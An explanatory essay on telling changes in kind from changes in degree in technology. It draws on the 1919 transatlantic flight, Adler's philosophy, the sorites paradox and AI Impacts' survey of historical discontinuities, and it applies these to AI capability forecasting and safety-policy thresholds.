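# How to tell whether a technology has become different in kind or only better in degree

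## What the question asks, and two ways of answering it

A technology can improve quantitatively, by doing the same job faster, cheaper or more reliably, or qualitatively, by becoming a different sort of thing. Much of the current argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is over which kind of improvement is happening. The distinction is older than computers, though, and is easier to examine in a case whose outcome everybody knows, such as crossing the Atlantic.

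Passenger liners crossed the ocean a little faster each decade for about eighty years. The paddle steamer *Great Western* set a record of about 10 knots in 1843, and the *Mauretania* reached 26 knots in 1909, a record among liners that stood for twenty years. On 14 June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown took off from Newfoundland in a converted Vickers Vimy bomber. They landed in an Irish bog about 16 hours later, having averaged about four times the speed of the best liner.

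Aeroplanes had become faster gradually. By 1910 the fastest of them flew at more than twice the *Mauretania*'s pace, and by 1913 the aeroplane speed record was already slightly above the Vimy's average over the ocean. The longest flight had also grown by stages, from 24 miles in 1905 to 146 in 1909, 628 in 1912 and 1,181 in 1914. But a plane that could not cross the Atlantic could not set a transatlantic speed record, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts the distance needed for a single hop at about 1,600 miles. When planes could fly that far, sixteen years of gains in speed showed up in the transatlantic record at once. Grace estimates that the Wright brothers' 1903 machine, which flew at about 30 miles an hour, would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it had had the range, and probably not ahead at all on a stricter comparison of average speeds.

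### Metric, trend and extrapolation

A metric is a quantity that someone chooses to represent how good a technology is, and choosing it involves several decisions. AI Impacts, the research group for which Grace conducted the wider survey, studied Atlantic crossings separately in *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel*. The researchers looked for the fastest recorded trips by any vehicle that carried, or could have carried, a living person. They used average speed rather than crossing time, which roughly corrects for differences in route length. This measure leaves out cost, comfort and safety, and it counts a bomber with two men in an open cockpit in the same way as a ship full of passengers.

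A trend is the pattern a metric follows over time, and extrapolation means extending that pattern past the last measurement. The two liner records above allow a rough extrapolation. Between 1843 and 1909 the record rose by 16 knots, or about a quarter of a knot a year. If it kept rising at that rate, a liner would match the aeroplane's 106 knots in about 2240, some 320 years after Alcock and Brown's flight. AI Impacts used many more records and put the aeroplane's lead at 351 years of past progress.

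The same two records fit constant percentage growth equally well, at about 1.5 per cent a year. On that curve, a liner reaches 106 knots in about 2006, and the aeroplane's lead shrinks to less than ninety years. Two records are not enough to determine which curve is right, so AI Impacts looked at the whole run of records and chose a linear or an exponential trend according to which appeared to fit. The number of years by which the aeroplane was early therefore depends on the trend chosen for ships as well as on the aeroplane's speed in 1919.

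### Four meanings of "qualitative advance"

So was the flight a qualitative advance? The phrase has at least four meanings:

- A jump in a measured trend is a single step that puts a metric many years ahead of where its past course would have put it.
- An ability that appears at a threshold is something the technology could not do at all until an underlying quantity, such as range, grew large enough.
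- A new working principle is a different physical effect or method for doing the job.
- A wider range of tasks means that the technology can do or learn more kinds of thing, including things its makers did not prepare it for.

The answer on the speed chart is plainly yes, and Grace lists the flight among ten large, clear jumps in the historical survey.

There was also a threshold, the ability to cross the Atlantic by air without stopping. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown, a United States Navy flying boat had crossed in several hops. That trip took more than ten days, at a time when a fast liner needed fewer than five, so it did not improve the speed record. The jump in speed came later, when Alcock and Brown crossed nonstop.

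Whether the Vimy's working principle was new depends on what one compares it with. It was new compared with a liner, because an aeroplane is held up by its wings while a liner floats. AI Impacts describes the flight as a relatively fundamental change in the means of crossing. But the Vimy was ordinary compared with any other aeroplane of 1919. Vickers had taken a wartime bomber and put extra petrol tanks where the bomb racks had been.

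People were arguing about the machine's historical importance within months of the landing, according to MacKinnon's *The first non-stop transatlantic flight*, written for the Science Museum in London. Vickers asked the authorities to house it near Stephenson's *Rocket*, the most famous early railway locomotive. General Seely, the Under-secretary of State for Air, thought it would interest later generations more than the *Rocket* did. Colonel Parkinson, who kept the museum's machinery collection, called the comparison ridiculous. He expected posterity to care more about the models of Henson and Stringfellow and of Maxim, nineteenth-century experimenters whose machines barely left the ground. Who has the better case depends on whether credit belongs to early work on the principle of powered flight, which favours Parkinson, or to what a machine could actually do, which favours Seely.

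The claim looks weakest when judged by the range of tasks. The Vimy carried two men and nearly 200 letters. The *Mauretania* had room for 2,300 passengers and made the trip in four and a half days, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Liner Transatlantic Crossing Times, 1833–1952*. The University of Cambridge's *The first non-stop transatlantic air crossing* dates the next aeroplane crossing to 1927 and notes that in the meantime airships, although slower, seemed the better prospect for long journeys. Pan American opened the first transatlantic passenger service by aeroplane in June 1939, with a flying boat that could seat up to 74, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* records that shipping companies began to give up their liner services only in the 1950s. Someone interested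 in how people in general got to New York could reasonably place the great change twenty or thirty years after 1919.

Each of these answers is defensible, and the people who hold them can agree on every date and speed. They disagree about which property matters and what to compare the aeroplane with. A claim that a technology has become different in kind is incomplete unless it specifies both.

### The same question about artificial intelligence

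Claims about AI need to be specified in the same way, and they use their own vocabulary. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting the next word or piece of a word, over and over. Its abilities come from training rather than from programmers writing them in by hand. In training, developers run the model on an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, often many billions of them, to improve its predictions. They then train it further by rewarding useful or correct answers.

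Training takes a great deal of processing power, which people in the field call "compute". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, use the word for all the processing power and hardware needed to develop and run AI systems. Scale is a broader term that covers the compute and text used to train a model and how many adjustable numbers the model contains. Scale plays much the same role in arguments about AI as range does in the story of the aeroplane. It is an underlying quantity that developers can increase by degrees, and the dispute is over whether abilities grow along with it or appear when it passes some point.

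The usual metric for a language model is its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so that their scores can no longer show much further improvement. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so anyone who wants a long trend for AI has to join many short ones together, whereas historians of shipping can follow one metric for eighty years. A test can also be too hard to be informative. If every model fails every question, they all score zero even if each is better than the last. Transatlantic speed would have been such a test for aeroplanes from 1903 until 1919, because none could yet make the crossing.

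### Two ways of judging

Retrospective case analysis means judging how technologies advance by examining past episodes whose outcome is known. It requires records good enough to reconstruct the metric before and after the event. It also requires a rule for choosing episodes, because dramatic ones come to mind first. To draw conclusions about the present, the analyst must also give a reason to think the present case resembles the old ones.

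Forward projection means judging what is coming by extending present scientific, technological and social trends. Its raw material is a series of recent measurements. The forecaster has to assume a shape for the curve, and should have some grounds for expecting whatever drives it to continue. For AI, Sarma and colleagues see real predictive value in three such inputs:

- trends in compute, which follow from the economics of hardware;
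- capital investment, since investors stand to lose money if they are wrong;
- scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers have observed between the scale of a model and its performance.

The Atlantic crossing illustrates both. A retrospective analyst starts from the landing in Ireland and works backwards, already knowing that the range of aeroplanes was the thing to watch. A forecaster in 1914 had to choose which trend to extend. The liner records would have given a best speed of 28 or 29 knots for 1919. The distance records for aeroplanes, which had grown eightfold in under five years, would have put a non-stop crossing about a year away, though the war then delayed any attempt. Somebody at the *Daily Mail* seems to have reasoned from distance too, because the newspaper offered £10,000 for a transatlantic flight in April 1913, when the longest flight on record was under 650 miles.

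### Who needs the answer

Forecasters need to distinguish a change in kind from a change in degree because extrapolation assumes that the trend will hold. Sarma and colleagues reviewed methods for predicting artificial general intelligence, which they define as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans across a wide range of fields. They recommend, among other things, monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extend existing trends. Building it requires deciding beforehand what would count as a discontinuity and in which metric.

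Several AI developers have written versions of the question into their safety policies. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company should have stronger precautions in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has a threshold for the automation of AI research. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. It will also treat the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI capabilities advancing at double the earlier rate, and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

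Doubling here means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. In the policy's example, an ordinary year multiplies the effective scale of training by nine (three times the compute, used three times as efficiently). Because progress compounds, a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81.

The two situations correspond to different ideas of a qualitative change. Replacing the whole research staff is an ability that the models either have or lack. A doubled rate is a change in the slope of a trend, which can happen without any single model doing anything new. The words "observe or expect" also allow the company to decide from measurements it already has or from a projection, though neither is easy. In February, Anthropic (2026) said it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed the research threshold then in force, and that doing so took assessments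 "more subjective than we would like".

Governments face the same difficulty with less access to the evidence. Officials can review their plans once a year if AI improves gradually, but if important abilities arrive abruptly, they need plans already in place and an agreed signal for using them. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to choose such signals in advance and tie them to observable events, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. Officials who adopt a signal are also choosing a meaning of "qualitative", and the choice affects when they act. For Atlantic crossings, a signal tied to the speed record would have come in June 1919, and one tied to regular passenger service by aeroplane would have come twenty years later.

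## Difference of degree and difference in kind

The American philosopher Mortimer Adler carefully defined "degree" and "kind" in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), a book about how humans differ from other animals. A review in The New York Review of Books described the book's main aim as showing what divides people who see humans as part of nature from people who do not. Adler's definitions also apply to technologies such as ships and aeroplanes.

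### Adler's scheme

Two things differ in degree when they share a property that varies continuously, like length or speed, and one has more of it. Adler's *Presentation on Intelligence* (2014, the text of a 1993 talk) gives the example of two airport runways, one longer than the other.

Two things differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks altogether, such as the backbone that vertebrates have and invertebrates lack. Adler's *Intellect* (2020), the reissue of a chapter written about twenty years after the book, adds that one such property is enough for a difference in kind, and that finding more makes the difference more certain but not larger. It also adds that things that differ in kind can still differ in degree in many other respects. So a critic who lists all the ways in which a new machine only does more of the same has not shown that it is the same kind of thing as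 the older ones.

Judith Economos explains in her conference paper *Identity and "The Difference"* (1968, reproduced by the RAND Corporation) that Adler's book treats a large difference of degree as a merely apparent difference in kind when intermediate examples are possible but none exist. For example, nothing crossed the Atlantic at 60 knots between the liner *Mauretania*'s record in 1909 and Alcock and Brown's flight in a bomber ten years later. Something could have, so the liner's speed and the bomber's differ only in degree.

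Other differences in kind are real but result from an underlying difference of degree. Adler's example is water. People can walk on ice, swim in liquid water and inhale the vapour, yet all three consist of the same molecules in different states of motion. Adler calls this a superficial difference in kind, and Economos gives the definition in logical form. Suppose x has a property Q that y lacks, and both have some amount of an underlying quantity P. The difference is superficial if x has more than some threshold N of P, y has less, and this explains why only x has Q. For the aeroplanes of 1919 and 1914, Q is the ability to cross the Atlantic without landing, P is range, and N is about 1,600 miles.

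"Superficial" here means "on the surface", and a superficial difference can still be important. The difference between ice and water is superficial in this sense, but the *Titanic* sank because it hit ice.

For Adler, a difference in kind is radical if crossing a threshold in an underlying quantity is never sufficient to produce it, though doing so may be necessary. He could grant, for example, that human thought needs a large and complex brain and still deny that such a brain is enough to produce it.

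Water is an imperfect example of a difference in kind, because liquid can turn into vapour without boiling. At ordinary pressure, water boils at a definite temperature. But if someone raises the pressure above about 218 atmospheres, heats the water past 374°C, and then lowers the pressure again, the liquid becomes vapour through a smooth fall in density. Intermediates between liquid and vapour are therefore possible, so by Adler's test this difference in kind is only apparent. Ice and liquid water are a safer example, because ice has an ordered crystal structure and physicists know of no similar way to avoid melting. A technology might likewise change abruptly along one line of development and gradually along another.

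### Three objections

Economos admired the care in Adler's scheme but thought its notion of "difference in kind" was weaker than it sounds. The clearest examples come from mathematics, where an odd number is not even and could not have been. But Adler also applies the notion when one thing merely happens to lack a property it could have had. Economos points out that, by this standard, even a one-armed man and a two-armed man differ in kind.

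That notion is too easily satisfied to support a claim about a historic leap. One remedy would be to say that two things differ in kind only if the one without the property could not have had it. This excludes the one-armed man, but it also excludes most technological cases, since an aeroplane of 1914 could have had bigger fuel tanks. A better restriction is to compare designs instead of individual specimens, and to count a property only if it changes what things of that design can do for some stated purpose. A flat tyre does not make an aeroplane a new design, though the ability to carry enough fuel to reach Ireland may.

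Radical differences in kind raise another difficulty. Every object differs from every other in being itself, and no two objects occupy exactly the same place at the same moment. No threshold in an underlying quantity explains these differences, so unless there is some limit on which properties count, everything differs radically in kind from everything else. Two identical bombers from the same factory would be as distinct as a bomber and a liner. Economos thought a suitable restriction could probably prevent this, but did not formulate one.

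A test for a difference in kind should leave out every property that refers to a particular individual, place or date. Claims about technology often rely on such properties. For example, Alcock and Brown's Vimy was the first aeroplane to fly the Atlantic non-stop, which no other machine can ever be. That is a good reason to put the Vimy in a museum, but it does not make the Vimy a different kind of thing from the second aeroplane to make the flight.

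People can also create a yes-or-no property by drawing a line across a scale. "Faster than 100 knots" is true of the Vimy and false of every liner, but it only marks a point on the scale of speed. Adler's definition excludes such properties, because a difference in kind must rest on a property that does not itself come in degrees. Likewise, when a developer announces that a machine has passed 90 per cent on a test, the threshold matters only if something else changes there, such as whether anyone still has to check the machine's work.

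Economos's last objection is harder to answer. Economos wondered whether all differences in kind, especially radical ones, depend on the model used to describe things, and left the question open. For example, a volume of gas has a temperature and a single molecule has none. The molecule has none because physicists do not define temperature for one molecule, not because they examined it and found none. This apparent difference in kind therefore seems to come partly from the way physicists describe gases.

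Counting only properties that make sense for both things would, if applied strictly, exclude some real differences. Under this rule, a thing "lacks" a property only if it makes sense to ask whether it has that property. In *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (2002), Aaron Sloman points out that if a computer has no file manager, there is no point in asking what levels of file protection it provides. The question has no answer because the computer lacks a component, and that is a fact about the machine.

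It helps to ask why the property is undefined. A single molecule has no temperature because temperature is a statistical property of many molecules together, whereas the computer is missing a part, and an engineer could point to where it would go. A difference in kind that depends on a model can still be informative if the person claiming it says which model they are using and what in the thing itself makes the description fail.

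### Whether small steps can add up to a new kind

Some people resist any talk of a new kind on the ground that the technology improved in small steps and no one step made the difference. This is an ancient argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), revised in 2025, notes that historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. "Sorites" comes from the Greek word for a heap, and the argument runs as follows:

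1. One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
2. If some number of grains does not make a heap, then one grain more does not make a heap either.
3. Therefore a million grains do not make a heap.

Suppose that one grain of sand is not a heap, and that adding one grain never turns something that is not a heap into one. Applying the second premise 999,999 times leads to the plainly false conclusion that a million grains are not a heap. In reverse, if a million grains make a heap, and taking one grain away never destroys a heap, then a single grain is a heap. Since this reasoning can prove both that there are no heaps and that everything is a heap, it cannot show that a technology has stayed the same in kind.

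The second premise fails, and in some cases it is easy to see where. An aeroplane with a range of 24 miles cannot cross the Atlantic nonstop. If adding one mile of range never turned an aeroplane that cannot cross into one that can, no aeroplane could cross. But Alcock and Brown flew across. The premise is false at about 1,600 miles. The exact figure changes with the wind from day to day, but on any given day one particular mile of range determines whether the aeroplane reaches land.

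Words with blurred edges are more difficult. Aeroplanes replaced liners as the usual way to cross the Atlantic, yet no single passenger who chose to fly brought the change about. Most philosophers who have written on the paradox still reject the second premise, or one of the many steps it sums up, but they disagree about how it fails:

- Epistemicists hold that "heap" has an exact boundary that nobody can discover. One particular grain does turn a non-heap into a heap, so the premise is simply false. Timothy Williamson, a leading defender of this view, argues that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, although nobody can know all the facts about that use.
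- Supervaluationists hold that the word has no exact boundary, but that speakers could give it one in many acceptable ways. They might start heaps at 50 grains, or at 60. The premise is false on every such choice, because each has a cut-off somewhere, but no one step is the cut-off on all of them.
- In fuzzy logic, statements can be true to a degree. Each step from one number of grains to the next falls short of complete truth by perhaps a millionth, and about a million such shortfalls use up all the truth there was at the start.

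Collins, in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders*, argues that epistemicism and supervaluationism both produce indefensible borders. Supervaluationism has particular trouble with higher-order vagueness, since the line between clear cases and borderline cases is itself blurred. Collins thinks fuzzy logic may do better. The choice among these accounts matters little for judging technologies, because on each of them a long series of small steps can lead from something that is clearly not a heap to something that clearly is.

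The opposite argument is that every change must be gradual because reality is continuous. The philosopher Stephen Clark takes reality to be continuous, and a reply to him, *Stephen Clark, the Laws of Logic and the Sorites*, objects that the examples are one-sided. There may be no particular moment at which night falls, but a vehicle that starts to move passes abruptly from rest to motion, even if its speed then builds up slowly. Each change has to be examined to see whether it is more like nightfall or more like a vehicle setting off.

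### Quantity into quality

A much bolder thesis is that accumulated changes in quantity produce new kinds by a law of nature. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel stated it, and Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, adopted it. In *Dialectics of Nature*, Engels writes that in physics "every change is a transformation of quantity into quality". He quotes Hegel's illustration that the temperature of water at first makes no difference to its being liquid. With more heating or cooling, the water eventually turns to steam or ice.

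In Adler's terms, Engels held that every difference in kind in physics is superficial, with some measurable quantity beneath it. This is sensible advice about where to look, but as a law it faces a dilemma over what counts as a new quality. Water heated from 20°C to 80°C stays liquid. If being hotter counts as a new quality, the law holds for every change, but only trivially. If it doesn't, the quantity has changed without producing a new quality, and the law gives no way of telling in advance which changes will produce one. A forecaster could not use it to predict anything about water without already knowing the boiling point.

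Chemistry provides another kind of counterexample. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, and dimethyl ether, a gas used in aerosol cans, have the same atoms in each molecule: two of carbon, six of hydrogen and one of oxygen. In ethanol the oxygen is near the end of the molecule, while in the ether it is between the two carbons. These different arrangements give the substances different properties. For example, ethanol boils at 78°C and the ether at about −24°C.

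Some Marxists also used the paradox of the heap to attack ordinary logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Georgi Plekhanov, who in 1908 cited the paradox as evidence that ordinary logic fails and that a "logic of contradiction" should supplement it. That conclusion was premature, because epistemicism, whatever its other problems, answers the paradox without changing logic.

### Many small breaks

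Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, thinks there are many small discontinuities between things that have minds and things that do not. He thinks people go wrong by looking for a single dividing line, failing to find it, and concluding that everything lies on a continuum. People arguing about other differences in kind also tend to assume that one great divide and a smooth continuum are the only possibilities.

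The main argument for this is that the structure of a design changes in whole steps, while quantities such as signal strength can vary smoothly. For example, a working program cannot contain half of an instruction of the form "if this happens, do that". Evolution also moves in steps, because genes do not vary continuously and any stretch of time contains a finite number of generations.

Sloman's argument requires the steps to be different from one another as well as discrete. A heap also grows in discrete steps, but each grain does what the last one did, and nobody thinks that each produces a new kind of heap. A new instruction, however, may let a program respond to something it previously ignored. Two programs that differ by one line can therefore behave very differently, which makes the second premise of the heap argument, that one small step never changes a thing's kind, less plausible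 for programs.

Sloman illustrates the point with a rough three-layer design for an animal or robot. The reactive layer responds automatically to what is happening. The deliberative layer can consider "what if" questions and make plans, and a third layer monitors and evaluates the other two. An animal with only the reactive layer can be startled but cannot feel apprehension, because apprehension involves considering something that has not happened yet. Making the reactive layer faster or more sensitive would not make the animal capable of apprehension.

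On Sloman's view, words like "understanding" and "intelligence" refer to loose clusters of separate abilities. People agree about cases where all the abilities are present or all are absent, and argue about the rest. Sloman compares two patients with brain damage, one who knows what is going on but can no longer care about it, and another who cares but cannot know. It would be odd to ask which patient is more aware. A doctor or a relative needs to know which abilities each patient has kept.

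Where to draw the boundary of such a word depends on what the word is being used for. Counting a circle as an ellipse is useful to mathematicians but not to wheel-makers. The disagreements over the 1919 flight were also about where to draw such a boundary.

Sloman's argument about instructions fits ordinary software better than language models, whose abilities come from many small adjustments during training. An outsider cannot identify the structural steps just by reading the code. New structures may still form inside a model during training, but experiments are needed to tell whether its abilities then appear suddenly, and researchers disagree about how to measure this.

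### Whether a technology could differ radically

Adler could not give a secure example of a radical difference outside the human mind. He expected that someone would find an underlying difference of degree in any case from the physical world or among living things below the human level. He acknowledged that this made his claim about humans look strange, since the human difference would be "the one and only breach in the continuity of nature". Technology seems to offer little help in finding another example. Even the nuclear weapon, about as abrupt a break as any in the history of weapons, depends on a difference of degree, because it works only above a critical mass.

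Adler's argument for the human exception starts from the premises that concepts are universal and that everything physical is particular. The concept of a triangle, for example, covers every possible triangle. He concluded that concepts cannot exist in a physical organ such as the brain. Economos accepted both premises but rejected the conclusion. A word is also general, yet people use it by making particular sounds on particular occasions. In the same way, a brain could think about triangles in general through particular physical states.

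Economos reports that Adler agreed his conclusion would be false if a machine could pass the Turing test by conversing in ordinary language as plausibly as a person. Current language models converse that well. On Adler's account, the use of language is the only observable evidence for concepts, so one cannot defend his conclusion by saying that the models produce the sentences without having the concepts. Adler also seems to have had doubts. The notes for the 1993 talk end with an unsolved problem that he found embarrassing "because it may show that I am wrong".

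The definition of a radical difference requires only that no threshold in an underlying quantity explains the difference. If it also required something immaterial, no technology could qualify, since engineers have only matter to work with. A difference in how parts are arranged could meet the definition as it stands. Adler came close to this possibility when he noted that the human brain has a speech area that, on his account, other animals lack. He asked whether such an anatomical difference would make the difference in behaviour radical, and said he was not prepared to answer.

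Two things may differ in kind when they differ in arrangement rather than amount. Ethanol and dimethyl ether contain the same atoms arranged differently, and two programs can be the same length though only one can sort a list. Someone could still measure the position of the oxygen atom on a scale and call the difference between the two chemicals a threshold, but that scale would describe the arrangement, not an amount of something a manufacturer could add. For technology, a practical test is whether more of an existing ingredient would have been enough. More fuel capacity enabled an aeroplane that could not cross the Atlantic to do so, but more coal would never have turned the steamship *Mauretania* into an aeroplane.

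### What a usable claim contains

Suppose a developer announces that its new AI model is different in kind because it "can do research". Research involves many abilities, so the developer first has to name a property that the new model has and the old one lacks, such as being able to finish a several-week software project without help. Then it has to explain why that property matters. The reason might be that an employer could hand over a whole project instead of supervising each part. A reader who doesn't employ programmers may care about a different property.

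The developer also needs to explain what caused the new ability, because the cause affects what other people should expect. If the cause is more computing power, the difference is superficial, and a competitor that buys enough hardware can probably reproduce it. If the cause is a new training method, extra hardware may not help a competitor who does not know the method, while one who learns it might catch up without buying any. If nobody knows the cause, the new ability may still be real and important, but it will be hard to predict the next one.

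## Jumps in a measured trend

A claim that some metric has jumped is easier to check than most claims about differences in kind, because nobody has to know what caused the jump. Checking it requires only a record of the metric and a way to extrapolate from it. AI Impacts applied the same procedure to several dozen trends, from the heights of ancient monuments to the ratings of chess programs, and expressed the size of every jump in years of past progress.

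### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers begin with a suspected leap, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine that separated cotton fibre from the seeds. They choose a metric that the invention might have changed and gather historical data on it. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists several metrics for the cotton gin, including cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth and the number of workers injured. One of these may jump while the others continue on trend. In practice, the choice of metric depends a good deal on which records survive.

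The researchers then model the past trend as linear (the same amount of progress each year) or exponential (the same percentage each year) unless the data very clearly follow another curve. In doubtful cases they lean towards exponential. They use the average rate between the first and last points of the relevant period. They reconsider the trend at each new record, and after two big jumps in a row they accept that a faster trend has begun.

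They can then convert a new record into years:

- On a linear trend, they divide the gain over the old record by the usual yearly gain, and subtract the years that have actually passed.
- On an exponential trend, they divide the logarithm of the ratio between the new record and the old one by the logarithm of the usual yearly growth factor, and again subtract the years that have passed.

Suppose a metric stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new machine takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took five, so the machine is 95 years ahead of the trend. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives a real example. The longest suspension bridge span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 in 1929, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres,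 which would have taken over a century at the earlier rate.

Because AI Impacts subtracts the elapsed time, it records no discontinuity when a metric stands still for a century and then catches up to its earlier trend in one step, however dramatic that step looked at the time.

AI Impacts counts an advance as a discontinuity if it is at least ten years ahead of the trend, and as a large one if it is at least a hundred years ahead. But a large lead is weak evidence by itself, because almost any step looks enormous against a trend that was barely rising. Nobody built anything taller than the tallest Egyptian pyramid for nearly four thousand years, so the average rate of progress in record heights since prehistory is tiny. The Eiffel Tower of 1889 was about 10,000 years ahead of that average, but 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest freestanding structure standing at the time.

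The researchers therefore call a discontinuity "robust" only if one of them judges that the new point lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier data. Sparse or erratic data leave many continuations plausible. Flashes of light from argon in 1943, for instance, were about a thousand years ahead of the trend in brightness, but Grace did not count them as robust. Somebody else might decide a few cases differently, but Grace would be surprised if the list of large robust events gained or lost more than three entries.

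### Nuclear explosives

Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it, so TNT scores 1. Over roughly a thousand years, the best score rose from about 0.5 to about 2. In 1945, *Fat Man*, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, scored about 4,500, even counting the weight of the whole bomb and not just the explosive.

The rounded figures above can illustrate how far ahead of the earlier trend the bomb was. The score rose from 0.5 to 2 in 1,000 years. If that growth was exponential, the score doubled every 500 years and would have taken a little over eleven more doublings, or about 5,600 years, to reach the bomb's 4,500. If it was linear, the score rose by 0.0015 a year and would have taken about three million years.

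AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* itself gives a figure of about 7,000 years. It also assumes exponential growth, but its doublings are slower because it starts from gunpowder in the year 800 and puts the best chemical explosive of 1942 slightly below 2. Leaving out the early gunpowder still gives more than 3,000 years. The exact number depends mostly on the choice of curve, but the jump is robust because the bomb is thousands of years ahead on every curve.

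AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump to the huge gap between the energy of nuclear reactions and that of chemical ones. People often attribute the abruptness to the chain reaction, which needs a critical mass of material to keep going. A bomb needs that critical mass to go off, but how far it outdoes TNT per kilogram depends on how much energy the reaction releases. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, adds that writers who compare AI with nuclear weapons are usually thinking of a single pile of fissile material going quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive. That change happens inside one device and has no bearing on the historical record of explosives.

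Explosives had improved slowly for a long time before the United States spent about 1 per cent of a year's national income, spread over several years, on the bomb. That spending probably contributed to the sudden progress. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the government may instead have spent so much because physicists could already see a large leap ahead. Both accounts may be partly true. The spending brought the date forward, but no amount of spending on chemical explosives would have produced a score of 4,500.

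The jump also disappears when the metric is cost per unit of explosive power. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920, while a bomb like *Fat Man* cost about $16,800 to manufacture for each ton of TNT it could replace. Spreading the cost of the whole project over the nine bombs built by the end of the 1946 tests raises that figure to $111,000. AI Impacts warns that these estimates are rough, but nothing in them indicates that early nuclear weapons were a cheaper way to make an explosion. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* reaches a different result by comparing them with firebombing on cost per death. By that measure, they were competitive during the war and about ten times cheaper by 1950, when the stockpile had passed a hundred.

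### The results of the 2020 survey

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in April 2020, lists the trends and the jumps in them. Ten events put at least one metric robustly more than a century ahead:

| Year | Event | Metric | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Largest ship | About 400 |
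| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | Greatest altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
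| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Strength of explosives for their mass | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | A ceramic containing yttrium, barium and copper | Highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

Five more events produced robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 put some metric at least ten years ahead of its trend, but those trends were too unclear for anyone to be confident that the jumps were real.

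Twelve of the trends, or about 32 per cent, contained at least one large robust jump. Grace gives the total number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another, and the full table of results uses 38, but the percentage rounds to 32 either way.

These shares are upper bounds for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends in which somebody suspected a jump. Its researchers looked for them by asking on social media, offering a reward for suggestions and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. In a discussion with readers, one researcher called this selection method a major limitation and said a random sample would support much stronger conclusions about how likely jumps are.

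On average, about 14 per cent of a trend's total progress came from large robust jumps, although the chance of one in any given year was only about one in a thousand. A forecaster who predicted every year that the trend would hold would almost always be right but would miss these jumps.

Jumps were also much more common in metrics that described a product's features than in metrics closer to its purpose. AI Impacts looked at 16 feature metrics, such as the size of a ship, and found an average of two large discontinuities per metric, including those that were not robust. It found none in six metrics closer to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. Features may be easier to measure, which would make their jumps easier to find.

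But there is also a good reason to expect the difference. When many people are trying to improve something, they tend to take each gain as soon as they can. Few people were trying to throw objects as high as possible before the Paris Gun, which the Germans built to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. Its shells carried little explosive and were too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building.

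### Jumps and changes of slope

A change of slope is a lasting change in how fast a metric improves. Grace found relatively sharp changes of slope in 15 trends, and in 14 of those trends at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but rose by 5.7 degrees a year after the 1987 discovery. The change was much sharper for explosives. Their best score had been doubling every few centuries, but it rose from 4,500 in 1945 to about 5 million by 1960, doubling roughly every year and a half.

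If the connection is real, someone who sees a jump should expect more fast progress to follow. Grace presents the connection as a quick observation that needs checking, and part of it follows from arithmetic. At the new rate for superconductors, an ordinary year brings about as much progress as fourteen years at the old rate. Until the researchers accept the new trend, an ordinary year can therefore count as a discontinuity of about thirteen years.

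A trend can also speed up without a large jump, or jump without a lasting increase in its growth rate. Land speed records began to rise by 164 miles an hour each year around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, after rising by 1.8. But the records came so close together that none was ten years ahead of the long-run average. The pyramids, by contrast, grew rapidly for a few generations, and then thousands of years passed without a new record. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern* also had no immediate successors.

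### How far ahead was the *Great Eastern*?

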